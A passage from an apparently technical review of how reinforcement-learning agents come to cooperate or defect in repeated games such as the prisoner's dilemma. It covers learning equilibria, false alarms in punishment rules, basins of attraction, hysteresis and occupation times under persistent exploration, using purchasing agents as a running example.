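| **Sensitive test (q = 0.55)** | −0.98, −1.38 | −0.91, −1.81 |
| **Lenient test (q = 0.95)** | −1.11, −1.11 | −1.41, −0.98 |

An owner gains 0.13 a step by switching to the exploiter when the other agent uses the lenient test. The sensitive test leaves the exploiter much worse off, but it also lowers an honest partner's payoff by 0.27 a step. The agent using the sensitive test seems to gain from its false alarms, probably because its partner doesn't retaliate while being punished. Both gains are 0.13 and uncertain, since the standard errors were as high as 0.1. When both agents used the sensitive test, they got −1.28 and −1.20.

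Clifton and Riché also calculated the equilibrium between two owners who choose among several versions of these agents. In that equilibrium, the second owner sends an exploiter 12% of the time, and the average payoffs are −1.23 and −1.08. When the agents continued beyond 4,000 steps, every combination in the study converged to cooperation, with payoffs within 0.03 of −1. The rule resists exploitation in the long run, but the purchasing agents complete only about 130 orders in six months, far fewer than 4,000.

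*Towards Cooperative Learning Equilibrium in Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier draft by Clifton and Riché from June 2020, gives a proof for an easier case, in which each agent can verify whether the other's actions match the agreed algorithm. Clifton and Riché divide time into blocks. In each block, an agent first learns a cooperative strategy and then uses it, unless its counterpart defected in the previous block, in which case it learns and uses a punishment. Learning takes up a shrinking share of the time. Under several technical assumptions, these rules form a learning equilibrium and converge to a (locally) welfare-maximizing outcome. One assumption is that early actions have no permanent effect on what the agents can later achieve, which Clifton and Riché call unrealistic and perhaps the most important obstacle to applying the result.

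The model also assumes that the owners fix their agents' learning rules before the agents meet. If the owners can change the rules later, the problem of renegotiation returns, because both might prefer to switch off the punishment after a defection.

### Disagreements and false alarms

Learning tit-for-tat checks whether the counterpart is maximizing one welfare function. In the prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, both sides are in the same position, so the same behaviour maximizes most reasonable welfare functions. Companies are rarely in the same position. Suppose one delivery plan is worth 10 to the manufacturer and 2 to the supplier, a second plan is worth 5 to each, and both get nothing without a deal. The first plan has the higher sum of payoffs, 12 against 10. The second has the higher Nash welfare, which multiplies each side's gain over having no deal, by 25 to 20. If the manufacturer's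 agent maximizes the sum and the supplier's agent maximizes the product, each is cooperating by its own standard, but each will see the other as a defector and punish it.

Clifton and Riché leave the choice of welfare function open and say that owners should ideally agree on one before deployment. Even if they agree, owners must report payoffs honestly, because an owner can shift the "cooperative" plan in its favour by misreporting what its agent values. Clifton and Riché consider the assumption that rewards are known perhaps their most restrictive.

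Even agents with the same welfare function can punish each other by mistake. The Coin Game often has several equally short paths to a coin, and in the earlier experiments an agent could treat its counterpart as a defector when the counterpart took a different path from the one predicted. Clifton and Riché avoided this by training the agents to keep their choices more random, and they report that the desired results took a fair amount of tuning.

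Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, avoid the problem by having their agent estimate how much its partner gained by taking an action other than the cooperative one. If the partner takes a different but equally good path, the gain is zero. Once the accumulated gains pass a threshold, the agent punishes for long enough that the partner loses more than it gained, and then cooperates again. However, the agent learns its strategies before deployment and does not change them afterwards, so it does not have to judge whether a partner is learning in the right direction.

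With any such threshold, reducing false alarms lets more cheating go undetected. In the running example with an exploration rate of 0.1, an otherwise cooperative agent defects by chance in 5% of rounds. Suppose its partner punishes three or more defections within a 20-round period. The cooperative agent would then trigger a false alarm in about 7.5% of periods. An agent that deliberately defects exactly twice in every period would never be punished. It would gain 0.4 each time, and its partner would lose 1.6. Waiting for a fourth defection reduces false alarms to about 1.6% of periods, but then the cheater can safely defect three times per period.

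Jacq, Perolat and colleagues (2020), in *Foolproof Cooperative Learning*, remove one source of false alarms by having the agents share their exploration times, so that nobody punishes a random action at those times. For a deliberate defection, the required number of punishments is

K = (payoff from defecting − payoff from cooperating) / (payoff from cooperating − payoff under punishment),

rounded up. In the running example this is 0.2/0.7, so one round of punishment is enough. Jacq and colleagues proved that their rule is a learning equilibrium for repeated games in which all agents are in symmetric positions. The proof requires the agents to see each other's rewards and to communicate, and it does not cover several agents that defect together.

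Theory also gives a reason to be cautious in judging a partner. Norman (2006), in *Learning to Forgive*, studied players who learn a repeated game by testing hypotheses about each other. If they are conservative enough about adopting new hypotheses, they spend almost all their time close to equilibria that are efficient and forgiving.

### Competition between learning rules

Owners may also copy whichever learning rule has worked best for others. McAvoy and colleagues modelled this as competition between selfish learning and a rule they call fairness-mediated team learning. Like a selfish learner, a team learner tries out slightly altered strategies, but it keeps a change either if it raises the sum of both payoffs or if it narrows the gap between them, depending on which goal it is pursuing at that moment. It pursues the sum with probability

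ω = exp(−(difference in payoffs)² / (2σ²)),

and fairness otherwise. With σ = 0.1, the value used for the standard prisoner's dilemma, ω is 1 when payoffs are equal, 0.61 when they differ by 0.1 and only 0.01 when they differ by 0.3.

When a selfish learner was paired with a team learner, more than 99% of pairs reached the efficient outcome, compared with about 6% when both learners were selfish. This works even if both agents start by always defecting. Payoffs are then equal but low, so the team learner begins to cooperate occasionally. When the selfish learner exploits this, the gap in payoffs grows, and the team learner makes its cooperation more conditional. Eventually it reaches a strategy against which the selfish learner earns more by cooperating. The team learner has to pursue both a high total payoff and fairness, because it gets exploited if it pursues only the total and often ends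 up with equal but low payoffs if it pursues only fairness.

McAvoy and colleagues then let the more successful learning rule spread through a population. The result depended on how many learning steps the agents took before their rules were compared. With fewer than about 20 steps, selfish learning took over. With somewhat more, either rule could take over if it was common enough at the start. After about 60 steps, team learning took over even if only one agent in 1,000 used it at first. A selfish learner still never earned less than the team learner it was paired with, but pairs of selfish learners earned so little that selfish learning did worse on average.

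Each of the sixty steps compares two strategies by their exact payoffs over a game that lasts 1,000 rounds on average. The purchasing agents would need much longer to make such comparisons from real orders, and owners who judge their agents by early results may favour selfish learning.

The advantage also depends on the game. In a prisoner's dilemma where taking turns at defecting is worse than mutual defection, a team learner raised the share of efficient outcomes only from 3% to 20%. In some other games, selfish learners already do about as well as possible on average, so team learning has no lasting advantage. The study also does not show that team learning is a learning equilibrium, because it tested team learning only against selfish learning, and an equilibrium would have to withstand every alternative. Team learning also requires knowledge of the partner's payoffs.

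Selfish learning can also lead to cooperation if partners keep changing. In *Selfish optimization and collective learning in populations* (2021), McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin simulated 1,000 selfish learners in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Fixed pairs mostly ended up defecting, but when the learners got a random new partner before every learning step, the average payoff fell at first, then rose to the level of full cooperation. The case against selfish learning is therefore strongest for long relationships between the same two agents.

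### Doing well against partners of unknown type

An owner may not know what learning rule its agent will face. *A general criterion and an algorithmic framework for learning in multi-agent systems* (Powers, Shoham and Vu, 2007) proposes a standard for a single agent's learning rule in this situation. For two players, the standard has three conditions, which must hold with high probability and within a small margin after an initial period of exploration.

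| Condition | Partner | Required average payoff | In the running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted optimality | Any type in a chosen target set | As much as the best response to that partner | 0.8 against tit-for-tat, 1 against an unconditional cooperator |
| Auto-compatibility | A copy of itself | No other outcome is better for one agent without being worse for the other | 0.8 each, or a lopsided split such as 0.4 and 0.9 |
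| Safety | Anyone | What the agent can guarantee itself | 0.1 |

If the target set contains only partners whose behaviour never depends on the past, the best response in the prisoner's dilemma is always to defect. An agent has a reason to learn to cooperate with tit-for-tat only if the set includes partners that react to its past actions.

Exploration can also do permanent damage. Powers and colleagues describe two possible partners: one cooperates until the agent first defects, the other cooperates until the agent first cooperates, and each then defects forever. No agent can do as well as possible against both, because its first action makes one of them defect forever. The standard therefore requires only the best payoff still available after exploration. An agent that defects once to test a grim-trigger partner can meet the standard while earning 0.1 a round from then on.

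The three conditions allow an agent to exploit an unconditional cooperator, and they don't require its rule to be a learning equilibrium. Powers and colleagues considered adding that requirement but found that it can conflict with safety. Their example is Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. With the payoffs that Jacq and colleagues use, each driver gets 2 if both swerve and 0 if they crash. If only one swerves, it gets 1 and the other gets 3. An agent can therefore guarantee itself at least 1 by swerving. An owner who knows that the other agent's rule is safe can install a program that always goes straight. The safe agent then has to swerve almost every time, and the owner gets nearly 3 a round. Two safe agents can't both get 3, so at least one owner would always gain by switching to this program.

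To deter this, an agent would have to go straight too and accept a payoff of 0, which is below the minimum that safety requires. The prisoner's dilemma has no such conflict, because defecting both punishes the other agent and guarantees the defector at least 0.1.

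## How long does cooperation take to form, and what tips it into defection?

An equilibrium is a combination of strategies at which learning can stop. Whether two agents reach one, and after how many updates, depends on their starting strategies and how each update changes them. If each agent's strategy is a single probability of cooperating, each pair of strategies is a point in a square, with mutual defection at one corner and mutual cooperation at the opposite corner. Each update moves the point, and its current position determines the next. This is a dynamical system, and mathematical tools for such systems can show where the point goes and how fast.

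### An equation for learning

Barfuss and colleagues model each update of an agent's strategy as

new x(s, a) = x(s, a) · exp(η · e(s, a)) / Z(s).

- x(s, a) is the probability that the agent takes action a when the environment is in state s.
- e(s, a) is the average prediction error: how much better the action turns out than the agent expected, counting both the reward now and the discounted value of the next state.
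- η is the effective learning rate, which sets how strongly an error changes the strategy.
- Z(s) is the sum of x(s, a) · exp(η · e(s, a)) over all available actions. Dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

An agent that is almost certain of its choice changes very slowly. Suppose η is 0.1 and the prediction error is 1 higher for cooperating than for defecting. The odds of cooperating grow by a factor of exp(0.1) ≈ 1.105. If the agent cooperates half the time, this raises its probability of cooperating from 0.50 to 0.525. If it cooperates with probability 0.001, the probability rises only to 0.0011.

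Using the average error requires a strong assumption. An ordinary Q-learning agent corrects its ratings from single experiences, so two runs from the same start can end differently. Here the error is averaged over everything the partner might do and every state that might follow, which removes chance altogether. *Supplementary Information for Collective Cooperative Intelligence* (Barfuss, 2024) gives three possible justifications: the agent replays an unlimited memory, gathers unlimited experience between updates, or has a perfect model of the environment and of its partner's current behaviour, though not of how the partner learns.

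### A public goods game that can collapse

Barfuss and colleagues apply the equation to a game with two agents and two states of the environment. In the prosperous state, each agent can pay 5 into a common pool. The game multiplies the pool by 1.2 and divides it equally, which gives a prisoner's dilemma:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 1 | −2 |
| **Defect** | 3 | 0 |

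Each defecting agent also adds 10 percentage points to the probability that the environment collapses in that round. Starting in the round of the collapse, both agents get −5 a round whatever they do. The environment has a 1% chance of recovering each round, so recovery takes 100 rounds on average. The agents see which state the environment is in but not their partner's past actions, so they can't punish each other for defecting, and only the risk of collapse can make cooperation worthwhile.

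Suppose the partner always cooperates. Defecting once earns 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × (−5) = 2.2 on average and cooperating earns 1, so defecting gains 1.2 now. It also adds a 10% chance of being in the collapsed state next round, where the agent gets 6 less per round until the environment recovers. Discounted, that loss comes to 6/(1 − 0.99δ). Cooperating is therefore better when

0.1 · δ · 6/(1 − 0.99δ) > 1.2, which means δ > 0.67.

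If the partner always defects, cooperating lowers the agent's immediate payoff by 1.3. It still reduces the risk of collapse by 10 percentage points, but the prosperous state is worth less because the partner adds nothing to the agent's payoff there and may cause a collapse anyway. Cooperating is then the better choice only if δ is above 0.91. When δ is between 0.67 and 0.91, each agent does best by matching the other's action, so both mutual cooperation and mutual defection can last.

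Barfuss and colleagues ran the equation from 250 random starting points at each of 31 discount factors (δ) to see which outcome learning reaches. They report that every start led to full defection when δ was below about 0.7 and to full cooperation when it was above about 0.85, with both outcomes possible in between. The range where both are possible is narrower here than the one calculated from the payoffs, because near the ends of the wider range one of the outcomes requires an unusual start, which random sampling mostly misses.

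The learning rate matters as well as the discount factor. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) describes a map of how often two learners cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma at different values of both. The map has a region of high cooperation, one of low cooperation and one of full defection.

### Where the agents start

The set of starting strategies from which learning leads to a given outcome is that outcome's basin of attraction. Its size shows how likely the outcome is if all starts are equally likely. In the public goods game, one line divides the square into a basin for cooperation and a basin for defection. For two agents that start out equally cooperative, the dividing point follows from the payoffs:

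| Discount factor | Both learn to cooperate if each starts by cooperating more than |
|---|---|
| 0.70 | 85% of the time |
| 0.75 | 62% |
| 0.80 | 40% |
| 0.85 | 21% |
| 0.90 | 4% |

The basin for cooperation thus grows gradually as δ rises, although the result of any particular start changes abruptly.

Agents that start with different probabilities of cooperating can also both learn to cooperate. At δ = 0.75, Barfuss let one agent start by cooperating 95% of the time and varied the other's initial probability of cooperating. Both agents learned to defect when that probability was 0.1647584 and to cooperate when it was 0.1647587, a difference too small to detect with any realistic measurement of their early behaviour.

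The dividing line contains a saddle point, where both agents cooperate about 62% of the time. Cooperating and defecting are equally good at this point, so learning stops. A pair of agents that starts elsewhere on the line moves towards the saddle point, while a pair that starts off the line eventually moves towards one of the corners. If it starts very close to the line, it first approaches the saddle point and lingers nearby, because the two actions are almost equally good there.

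The two runs closest to the line both seemed to have converged after about 180 updates. They stayed level for more than 200 updates and then moved toward opposite corners. Such a plateau has no maximum length. Near a saddle point, the distance from the line grows by a roughly constant percentage per update, so each tenfold reduction in the initial distance lengthens the plateau by about the same number of updates.

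### How long learning takes

Researchers call this delay critical slowing down. In the runs with one highly cooperative agent, the pair took about ten times as long to settle when it started on the dividing line as when it started near full cooperation, and about four times as long as when it started near full defection. It was also slow to settle from starts somewhat further from the line, needing 296 updates to reach defection from an initial probability of 0.15 and 253 to reach cooperation from 0.20.

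Learning also slows when the discount factor approaches the range where the outcome changes. Learning at a δ of around 0.75 took about twice as long as at low discount factors and about ten times as long as at high ones. Barfuss and colleagues suggest that early-warning indicators from the study of complex systems could reveal that a group of learners is near such a threshold. One common indicator is slower recovery from small disturbances. For the purchasing agents, this would mean checking whether honest forecasts are taking longer to return after each late delivery.

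But each update in this model takes many interactions. Suppose the purchasing agents needed 50 orders to estimate the average errors well enough for one update. At one order per working day, 250 updates would take about 48 years. Cooperation could form within a few months only if the agents started well inside its basin or learned much more from each order.

### Why restoring old conditions may not be enough

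In the runs described so far, the discount factor δ was fixed. Barfuss and colleagues also slowly raised and then lowered δ while the agents kept learning. The agents began by defecting and switched to cooperation when δ reached about 0.83. As δ fell, they kept cooperating until it reached about 0.7, then returned to defection. Between these two values, their behavior depended on earlier values of δ, an effect called hysteresis.

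Suppose the purchasing agents faced the same incentives as the agents in this game and cooperated at δ = 0.8, where δ is the probability that their relationship continues. A rumour that the manufacturer will change suppliers lowers δ to 0.65 for long enough that both agents learn to defect. The manufacturer then denies the rumour and δ returns to 0.8, but the agents continue to defect, although they would have kept cooperating if the rumour had never spread. To restore cooperation, the companies would have to raise δ above 0.83 or reset the agents to more cooperative strategies.

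The exact tipping points depend on the learning rule. With the rule used in the earlier runs, the agents' action probabilities came so close to 0 or 1 that they could no longer visibly respond to changes in δ. Barfuss therefore used agents that always explore a little, and chose how strongly they prefer better actions by trial and error. Agents that explore less could keep their old behavior for longer after δ changes.

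*Emergence of cooperation* (2026) simulates agents that learn from rewards while their reputations change. As a payoff parameter that favours defection increased, the population jumped from full cooperation to full defection at a threshold, near which the outcome depended on the initial conditions. Close to the threshold, cooperation collapsed almost completely but could later recover, while at higher values of the parameter it never did. An observer who stopped the simulation during the collapse could not easily have told whether cooperation would recover.

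### What a flat learning curve can hide

Given these results, a flat learning curve is weak evidence of stability, because cooperation could stay level for several months near a saddle point as well as at a stable equilibrium. Wolfe and Plotkin's population reached a cooperative state close to generous tit-for-tat, which they describe as a slow transient. They expect that the population would truly converge to this state if the agents' learning rates decreased over time.

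The rate of cooperation can also stay level while the strategies behind it keep changing. Geng and colleagues let a population learn which of 100 strategies to use. Each strategy set the probability of cooperating after the partner had cooperated and after it had defected. The population went from always defecting through tit-for-tat to generous tit-for-tat. It then entered an endless cycle between generous tit-for-tat, unconditional cooperation and a strategy that does the opposite of tit-for-tat. Payoffs stayed close to those of full cooperation throughout the cycle, but the agents would have responded to a defector very differently at different points in it.

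Disturbing the agents gives better evidence. A developer can restart training from less cooperative strategies to estimate the size of the basin, or make one agent defect for a while and measure how long recovery takes. Changing a condition slowly in one direction and then back would reveal any hysteresis. These tests are easier to run on simulated copies of the agents than on agents handling real orders.

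### When does caring about the future help?

In the public goods game, agents have one reason to cooperate, the risk of collapse. In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, Geng and colleagues derive conditions for cooperation based on several other reasons. They prove that learning returns to a set of strategies after a small disturbance if, in every situation an agent can observe, the action its strategy prescribes earns strictly more in the long run than any alternative. This holds for Q-learning and for actor-critic learning, which uses estimated values to adjust action probabilities directly.

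Most of their models use the donation game, in which an agent can pay a cost c to give its partner a benefit b. For agents that rarely explore, cooperation is stable under these conditions:

| Why cooperation can pay | Strategy | Condition | With the values used in the simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same partners meet again | Win-stay lose-shift | δ > c/(b − c) | δ > 0.25 |
| Others can see an agent's reputation with probability q | Cooperate only with partners in good standing | δq > c/b | δ > 0.22 |
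| Any defection lowers the benefit from b₁ to b₂ in the next round | Always cooperate | δ > c/(b₁ − b₂) | δ > 0.33 |
| Defection by members of a group of k lowers the multiplier of their common pool from r₁ to r₂ | Always cooperate | k < r₁ + δ(r₁ − r₂), if δ(r₁ − r₂) ≥ 1 | At most 4 members at δ = 0.999 |

The first condition is the familiar threshold for win-stay lose-shift, written for the donation game. The group condition is stricter for larger groups because each member has less influence on the environment.

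Mutual defection is also stable in all four models when exploration is rare, so the conditions show that cooperation has a basin of attraction but not how large it is. In the main simulations, agents learned to cooperate even though they initially rated defection higher. These simulations all used δ = 0.999, which confirms that cooperation can form when δ is far above the thresholds. They did not test how reliably it forms when δ is just above them.

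Caring more about the future can make a cooperative strategy unstable. With b = 5, c = 1 and an exploration rate of 0.1, grim trigger is stable only if δ is between 0.23 and 0.89. After a defection, an agent that is patient enough would rather keep cooperating until its partner happens to do the same and cooperation resumes, so it abandons grim trigger. Win-stay lose-shift has no such upper limit, and with the same values it is stable whenever δ is above 0.32.

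Geng and colleagues also found cooperation that does not depend on future rewards. In a single-round donation game, defecting always earns more than cooperating. Yet two Q-learning agents that start with identical, optimistic ratings can learn to cooperate most of the time if their exploration rate is below 1 − √(c/b). While both cooperate, they rarely try defecting, so their rating of it is out of date. When that rating becomes the higher one, both defect, their payoffs drop, and the rating quickly falls again. With b = 2 and c = 1, the agents cooperate in about 99% of rounds at an exploration rate of 0.01 and in about 76% at 0.2. Above 0.29, this cooperation disappears. If cooperation disappears when agents explore more, they may have been cooperating only because they had not learned enough about defecting.

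### What the equations leave out

Chance affects which basin a group of agents ends up in, but the equations of Barfuss and colleagues leave it out. Real agents learn from limited samples, so their updates contain random errors. Geng and colleagues show that these errors shrink with the square root of the number of interactions each update uses. In a game where mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both stable, agents that used smaller samples escaped from defection faster. Random errors can also push agents out of cooperation, as can continued exploration.

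The small number of agents and states is less of a problem than it may seem. *Emergent Fast-Slow Dynamics in Multi-Agent Q-Learning for Networked Stochastic Games* (Geng, Barfuss and Chen) derives equations for a whole network of learners and compares them with simulations of 100 agents. At δ = 0.8, the agents learned to cooperate fully when defection degraded the environment, as the equations predicted, but not when both states of the environment gave the same rewards. The simplest version of the theory assumes that the environment settles before the agents' ratings change much. This held only for learning rates below about 0.001, so that version may fail for agents that change their behaviour substantially after a few interactions.

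Language models differ from these agents in more basic ways. The public goods game has a ready-made action called "cooperate", and two probabilities describe everything the pair can do. A purchasing agent built on a language model has to work out which messages, forecasts and concessions amount to cooperation. Its strategy depends on billions of weights, and training it on one kind of situation can change its behaviour in others, whereas the equation updates each state separately. The agent can also adapt within a conversation without changing its weights, which the equation doesn't represent.

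Barfuss and colleagues think it highly likely that multiple stable outcomes, abrupt transitions and hysteresis also occur in large learning systems, but they list the conditions that produce them as an open research question. The thresholds of 0.7 and 0.83 come from one small game and can't be applied to deployed agents. A developer would have to measure where those agents tip into defection, and 250 random starts are too few to map a basin with billions of dimensions.

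## If agents never stop exploring, how much of the time do they cooperate?

Agents that never stop exploring keep moving between cooperative and uncooperative strategies, because a run of unlucky experiments can reverse the ratings that led them to either. Letting exploration fade would prevent this, but the agents could then miss changes in their environment. For example, when a supplier opens a second plant and can deliver sooner, the manufacturer's agent will find out only if it sometimes makes a request that it rates below the alternatives.

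Meylahn and Schäfer therefore keep the exploration and learning rates constant and ask what fraction of the time two agents play cooperative strategies. This assumption suits changing markets better than stable ones. Exploring forever is wasteful in an unchanging environment, as Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan (2024) point out in *The Illusion of Collusion*, so some owners will have a reason to reduce their agents' exploration over time.

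The occupation time of a pair of strategies is the fraction of rounds in which the agents hold that pair. If both agents hold win-stay lose-shift for 700 of 1,000 rounds and always-defect for the other 300, the occupation times are 0.7 and 0.3. This measure makes stability a matter of degree. Meylahn and Schäfer argue that it suits regulators, because the harm from high prices depends on how long firms charge them.

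Agents that have learned a cooperative strategy still defect in some rounds if they never stop exploring. At an exploration rate of 0.1, each agent departs from its strategy 5% of the time. Two win-stay lose-shift players then both cooperate in about 82% of rounds and both defect in about 9%. Two grim-trigger players both cooperate in only 2.5% of rounds because they rarely recover from a stray defection, so Meylahn and Schäfer count grim trigger as uncooperative.

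### What the model proves about the long run

The two agents are Q-learners with a memory of one round, so at any moment they hold one of 256 pairs of strategies. The current pair doesn't determine how soon they switch to another. An agent that rates cooperating and defecting almost equally in some situation can change its strategy after one round, while an agent with the same strategy but a wide gap between its ratings may need many rounds.

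Meylahn and Schäfer prove that, if the learning rate is small enough, the agents return again and again to every pair in which each strategy is the best response to some strategy. The proof has three steps:

1. Because both agents explore, any finite sequence of actions has some chance of occurring. This includes sequences in which the partner appears to follow a given strategy throughout, whatever its real strategy is.
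2. An earlier result on Q-learning limits how far an agent's ratings are likely to be from the correct ones after such a sequence. If the learning rate is small, the agent has some chance of learning the best response to the strategy it appears to face.
3. The same can happen in every later block of rounds, from any starting point, so it happens infinitely often.

Always defect is the best response to itself, and win-stay lose-shift is the best response to itself whenever it is an equilibrium. Therefore, neither defection nor cooperation is permanent in this model.

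We can conclude little from the theorem about behavior over realistic periods. At an exploration rate of 0.1, a particular sequence of 100 rounds can have a probability as low as 0.05²⁰⁰, or about 10⁻²⁶⁰. The proof also requires very slow learning. In the running example with δ = 0.8 and ε = 0.1, its formula requires a learning rate below roughly 0.00000001, whereas the main simulations use rates of 0.1 to 0.2.

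The theorem also doesn't show that the occupation times converge. Meylahn and Schäfer conjecture that, for a small enough learning rate, the occupation times converge to a single distribution that doesn't depend on where the agents started. A proof might use a technical condition called the strong Feller property, but it is unclear whether the model satisfies it. The simulations are consistent with the conjecture.

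### Which strategy is harder to dislodge?

Meylahn and Schäfer use a heuristic argument to predict which strategies agents play most of the time. Agents leave an equilibrium when the lower-rated of the two actions becomes the higher-rated one in any of the four situations. This is less likely when the gap between the ratings is wide, so Meylahn and Schäfer compare the smallest gap under win-stay lose-shift with the smallest gap under always defect.

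Take ε close to 0, and suppose two win-stay lose-shift players have just cooperated. On the scale of the payoffs, continuing to cooperate is worth R. Defecting once brings T now, P in the next round and R from then on, which is worth

(1 − δ)T + (1 − δ)δP + δ²R.

Subtracting this from R leaves a gap of

(1 − δ) · [(R − T) + δ(R − P)].

The gap is the same after mutual defection as after mutual cooperation. It is larger after one agent has defected alone, so the strategy is weakest when both agents have just made the same move. If both agents always defect, an agent that cooperates once gets S instead of P and doesn't affect later play, so the gap is (1 − δ) · (P − S) in every situation.

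The factor 1 − δ appears in both gaps and cancels out. Win-stay lose-shift is harder to dislodge when (R − T) + δ(R − P) > P − S, or

δ > (T + P − R − S)/(R − P).

In the running example this is 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. Win-stay lose-shift is an equilibrium above 0.29, so between 0.29 and 0.43 agents can sustain cooperation but should spend more of their time defecting. At δ = 0.8, the gaps are 0.072 for win-stay lose-shift and 0.02 for always defect.

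With exploration included, the threshold becomes

δ > 2(T + P − R − S) / {(1 − ε) · [2(R − P) + ε(P + S − R − T)]}.

The table shows how it moves in the running example. The gaps are for δ = 0.8 and leave out the common factor.

| Exploration rate | Gap under win-stay lose-shift | Gap under always defect | Win-stay lose-shift is an equilibrium above | Cooperation should dominate above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
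| Near 0 | 0.36 | 0.10 | δ = 0.29 | δ = 0.43 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.11 | δ = 0.35 | δ = 0.54 |
| 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.11 | δ = 0.45 | δ = 0.71 |

Exploration reduces the advantage of cooperating but barely changes the advantage of defecting. Cooperation is worthwhile because of the later rewards it leads to, and random defections make those rewards less certain. An agent facing a constant defector loses about 0.1 by cooperating, whether or not its partner explores. Based on the boundary, cooperation at δ = 0.8 should stop dominating once the exploration rate passes about 0.24.

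The payoff from cooperation, R, matters just as much. If R falls from 0.8 to 0.6 while ε is 0.1, the threshold for δ rises to 1.31. No discount factor is that high, so the boundary predicts that cooperation won't dominate however patient the agents are. Win-stay lose-shift isn't an equilibrium at those values of R and ε. If R stays at 0.6 and ε is close to 0, win-stay lose-shift is an equilibrium when δ is above 0.8, but the boundary still requires δ to exceed 1 for cooperation to dominate. At δ = 0.8 and ε = 0.1, R has to be at least about 0.72 for cooperation to dominate.

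### How well does the boundary predict behaviour?

Meylahn and Schäfer ran ten simulations of 200 million rounds for each of 13,680 combinations of payoffs, discount factors, exploration rates and learning rates. The starting ratings ranged from all at the maximum to all at the minimum, and included those for each of the three equilibria.

The boundary's macro F1 score was between 0.85 and 0.95 across the settings. This score measures how well a rule separates two outcomes, and both missed cases and false alarms lower it. A perfect rule scores 1, and a rule that always gives the same answer scores at most 0.5. No number in the boundary was fitted to the simulations, and shifting the boundary in any direction made its predictions worse. An earlier study, *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Schaefer, 2022), found a similar boundary for exploration rates between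 0.01 and 0.1, but with a correction factor estimated from the simulated data.

The cooperation score depends on which strategies count as cooperative. The main test tracks five strategies, each counted only when both agents use it at once. Together they account for 77% to 90% of the time on average, depending on the learning and exploration rates. Meylahn and Schäfer count three of them as cooperative: win-stay lose-shift, always cooperate, and a strategy that cooperates only after mutual defection. Two agents using the last strategy alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, so they would average 0.45 in the running example, compared with 0.8 for steady cooperation.

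Looking only at actions gives a mixed picture:

| What the boundary has to predict | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Whether both agents defect in most rounds | About 0.95 |
| Whether both agents cooperate in at least half of all rounds | 0.6 to 0.7 |
| Whether they cooperate at least half as often as two win-stay lose-shift players would | 0.7 to 0.9 |

Beyond the boundary, then, agents no longer defect most of the time, but this does not mean they cooperate most of the time. Both near the boundary and beyond it, one agent often defects while the other cooperates. The agents share the two roles about equally, so in the running example each averages 0.5 in such rounds, which is better than the 0.1 from mutual defection but well below the 0.8 from mutual cooperation.

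The boundary also leaves out the size of the random fluctuations in agents' ratings. How long agents stay in an equilibrium depends on this size as well as on the gap that the fluctuations must close. Meylahn and Schäfer consider only the gap, reasoning that agents explore equally often in every equilibrium. But they acknowledge that the fluctuations also depend on the payoffs, and these vary more between win-stay lose-shift players than between constant defectors. The formula also omits the learning rate, which sets how far one surprising payoff moves a rating.

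The most serious limit is that when agents explore rarely and learn slowly, 200 million rounds are too few for their behavior to stop depending on where they started. Meylahn and Schäfer counted a setting as settled only if the occupation times from all ten starts agreed to within 0.05. The exploration rate needed to meet this standard grows roughly in proportion to δ/α, so halving the learning rate α about doubles it. They therefore limited the main tests to learning and exploration rates of 0.1 to 0.2 and discount factors of at most 0.85. When they set both rates to 0.025, the F1 score fell to 0.82, and the boundary missed about a third of the cases of one outcome.

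Slow, cautious learning may still be good for cooperation. Barfuss and Meylahn (2022), in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, found that the noise in learning from limited samples doubled the final rate of cooperation, to as much as 80%, when agents were patient, explored little and had a small learning rate. They also report a trade-off between the chance of cooperation and the time needed to reach it. For two purchasing agents with one order a day, how often they cooperate in the long run may matter less than how they behave at the start and how long that behavior lasts.

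### What remains when exploration becomes very rare

An older method from game theory compares equilibria under persistent mistakes by finding which states are stochastically stable. A state is stochastically stable if the agents spend almost all their time in it as the rate of mistakes approaches zero. *Emergence of specialized third-party enforcement* describes the method as comparing how many mistakes it takes to enter and leave each basin of attraction.

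*Reinforcement Learning in a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Dolgopolov, 2021) applies this method to Q-learners without memory, which keep one rating for cooperating and one for defecting. With ε-greedy exploration, only mutual defection is stochastically stable. One agent experimenting at a time is enough to end cooperation, but mutual defection ends only if both agents try cooperating in the same round, because an agent that cooperates alone gets the sucker's payoff and rates cooperation even lower. The probability of a single experiment is proportional to ε and that of a joint one to ε², so as ε shrinks, escapes from defection become ever rarer compared with escapes from cooperation.

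The result can reverse if agents are more likely to try an action when its rating is close to the best one, as in logit exploration. In Dolgopolov's analysis, the difficulty of an experiment is then the difference between the best rating and the rating of the action tried. In the running example, if the learning rate is at least 0.125, one joint experiment is enough to leave mutual defection, with a difficulty of 0.1 for each agent and 0.2 in total. Leaving mutual cooperation is harder because an agent has to try an action it rates 0.7 lower, so cooperation is the stochastically stable outcome. Slower learners need more joint experiments to leave mutual defection, and by Dolgopolov's formula defection is the stochastically stable outcome when the learning rate is below about 0.022.

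Douglas and colleagues obtained a similar contrast for bandit algorithms, which learn the average payoff of each action and have no information about the other agent. Two such agents never cooperate in the long run if both use constant ε-greedy exploration. They sometimes do if exploration fades, and identical agents always do if their algorithm contains no randomness. Two identical programs with the same history choose the same action in every round, so each receives only 0.8 for cooperating and 0.1 for defecting, and estimates that cooperating is better. With independent random exploration, an agent sometimes defects while the other cooperates, and the payoff from that round enters its estimate for defecting.

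Meylahn and Schäfer's agents can cooperate more often under the same kind of exploration because they remember the last round and can respond to a defection. A memoryless agent can't respond, so its partner eventually learns that defecting always earns a higher reward.

The long-run outcome can take a long time to arrive, however. Xu and Zhao (2024), in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion: Sure to Fail, Slow to Fall*, use stochastic stability to identify that outcome for memoryless Q-learners. They find that collusion can persist in the short run but can't last forever. *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (2026) extends the approach to agents that test and revise beliefs about their opponents in repeated games, and connects persistent collusion to how designers set up exploration.

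### Did earlier cooperation come from fading exploration?

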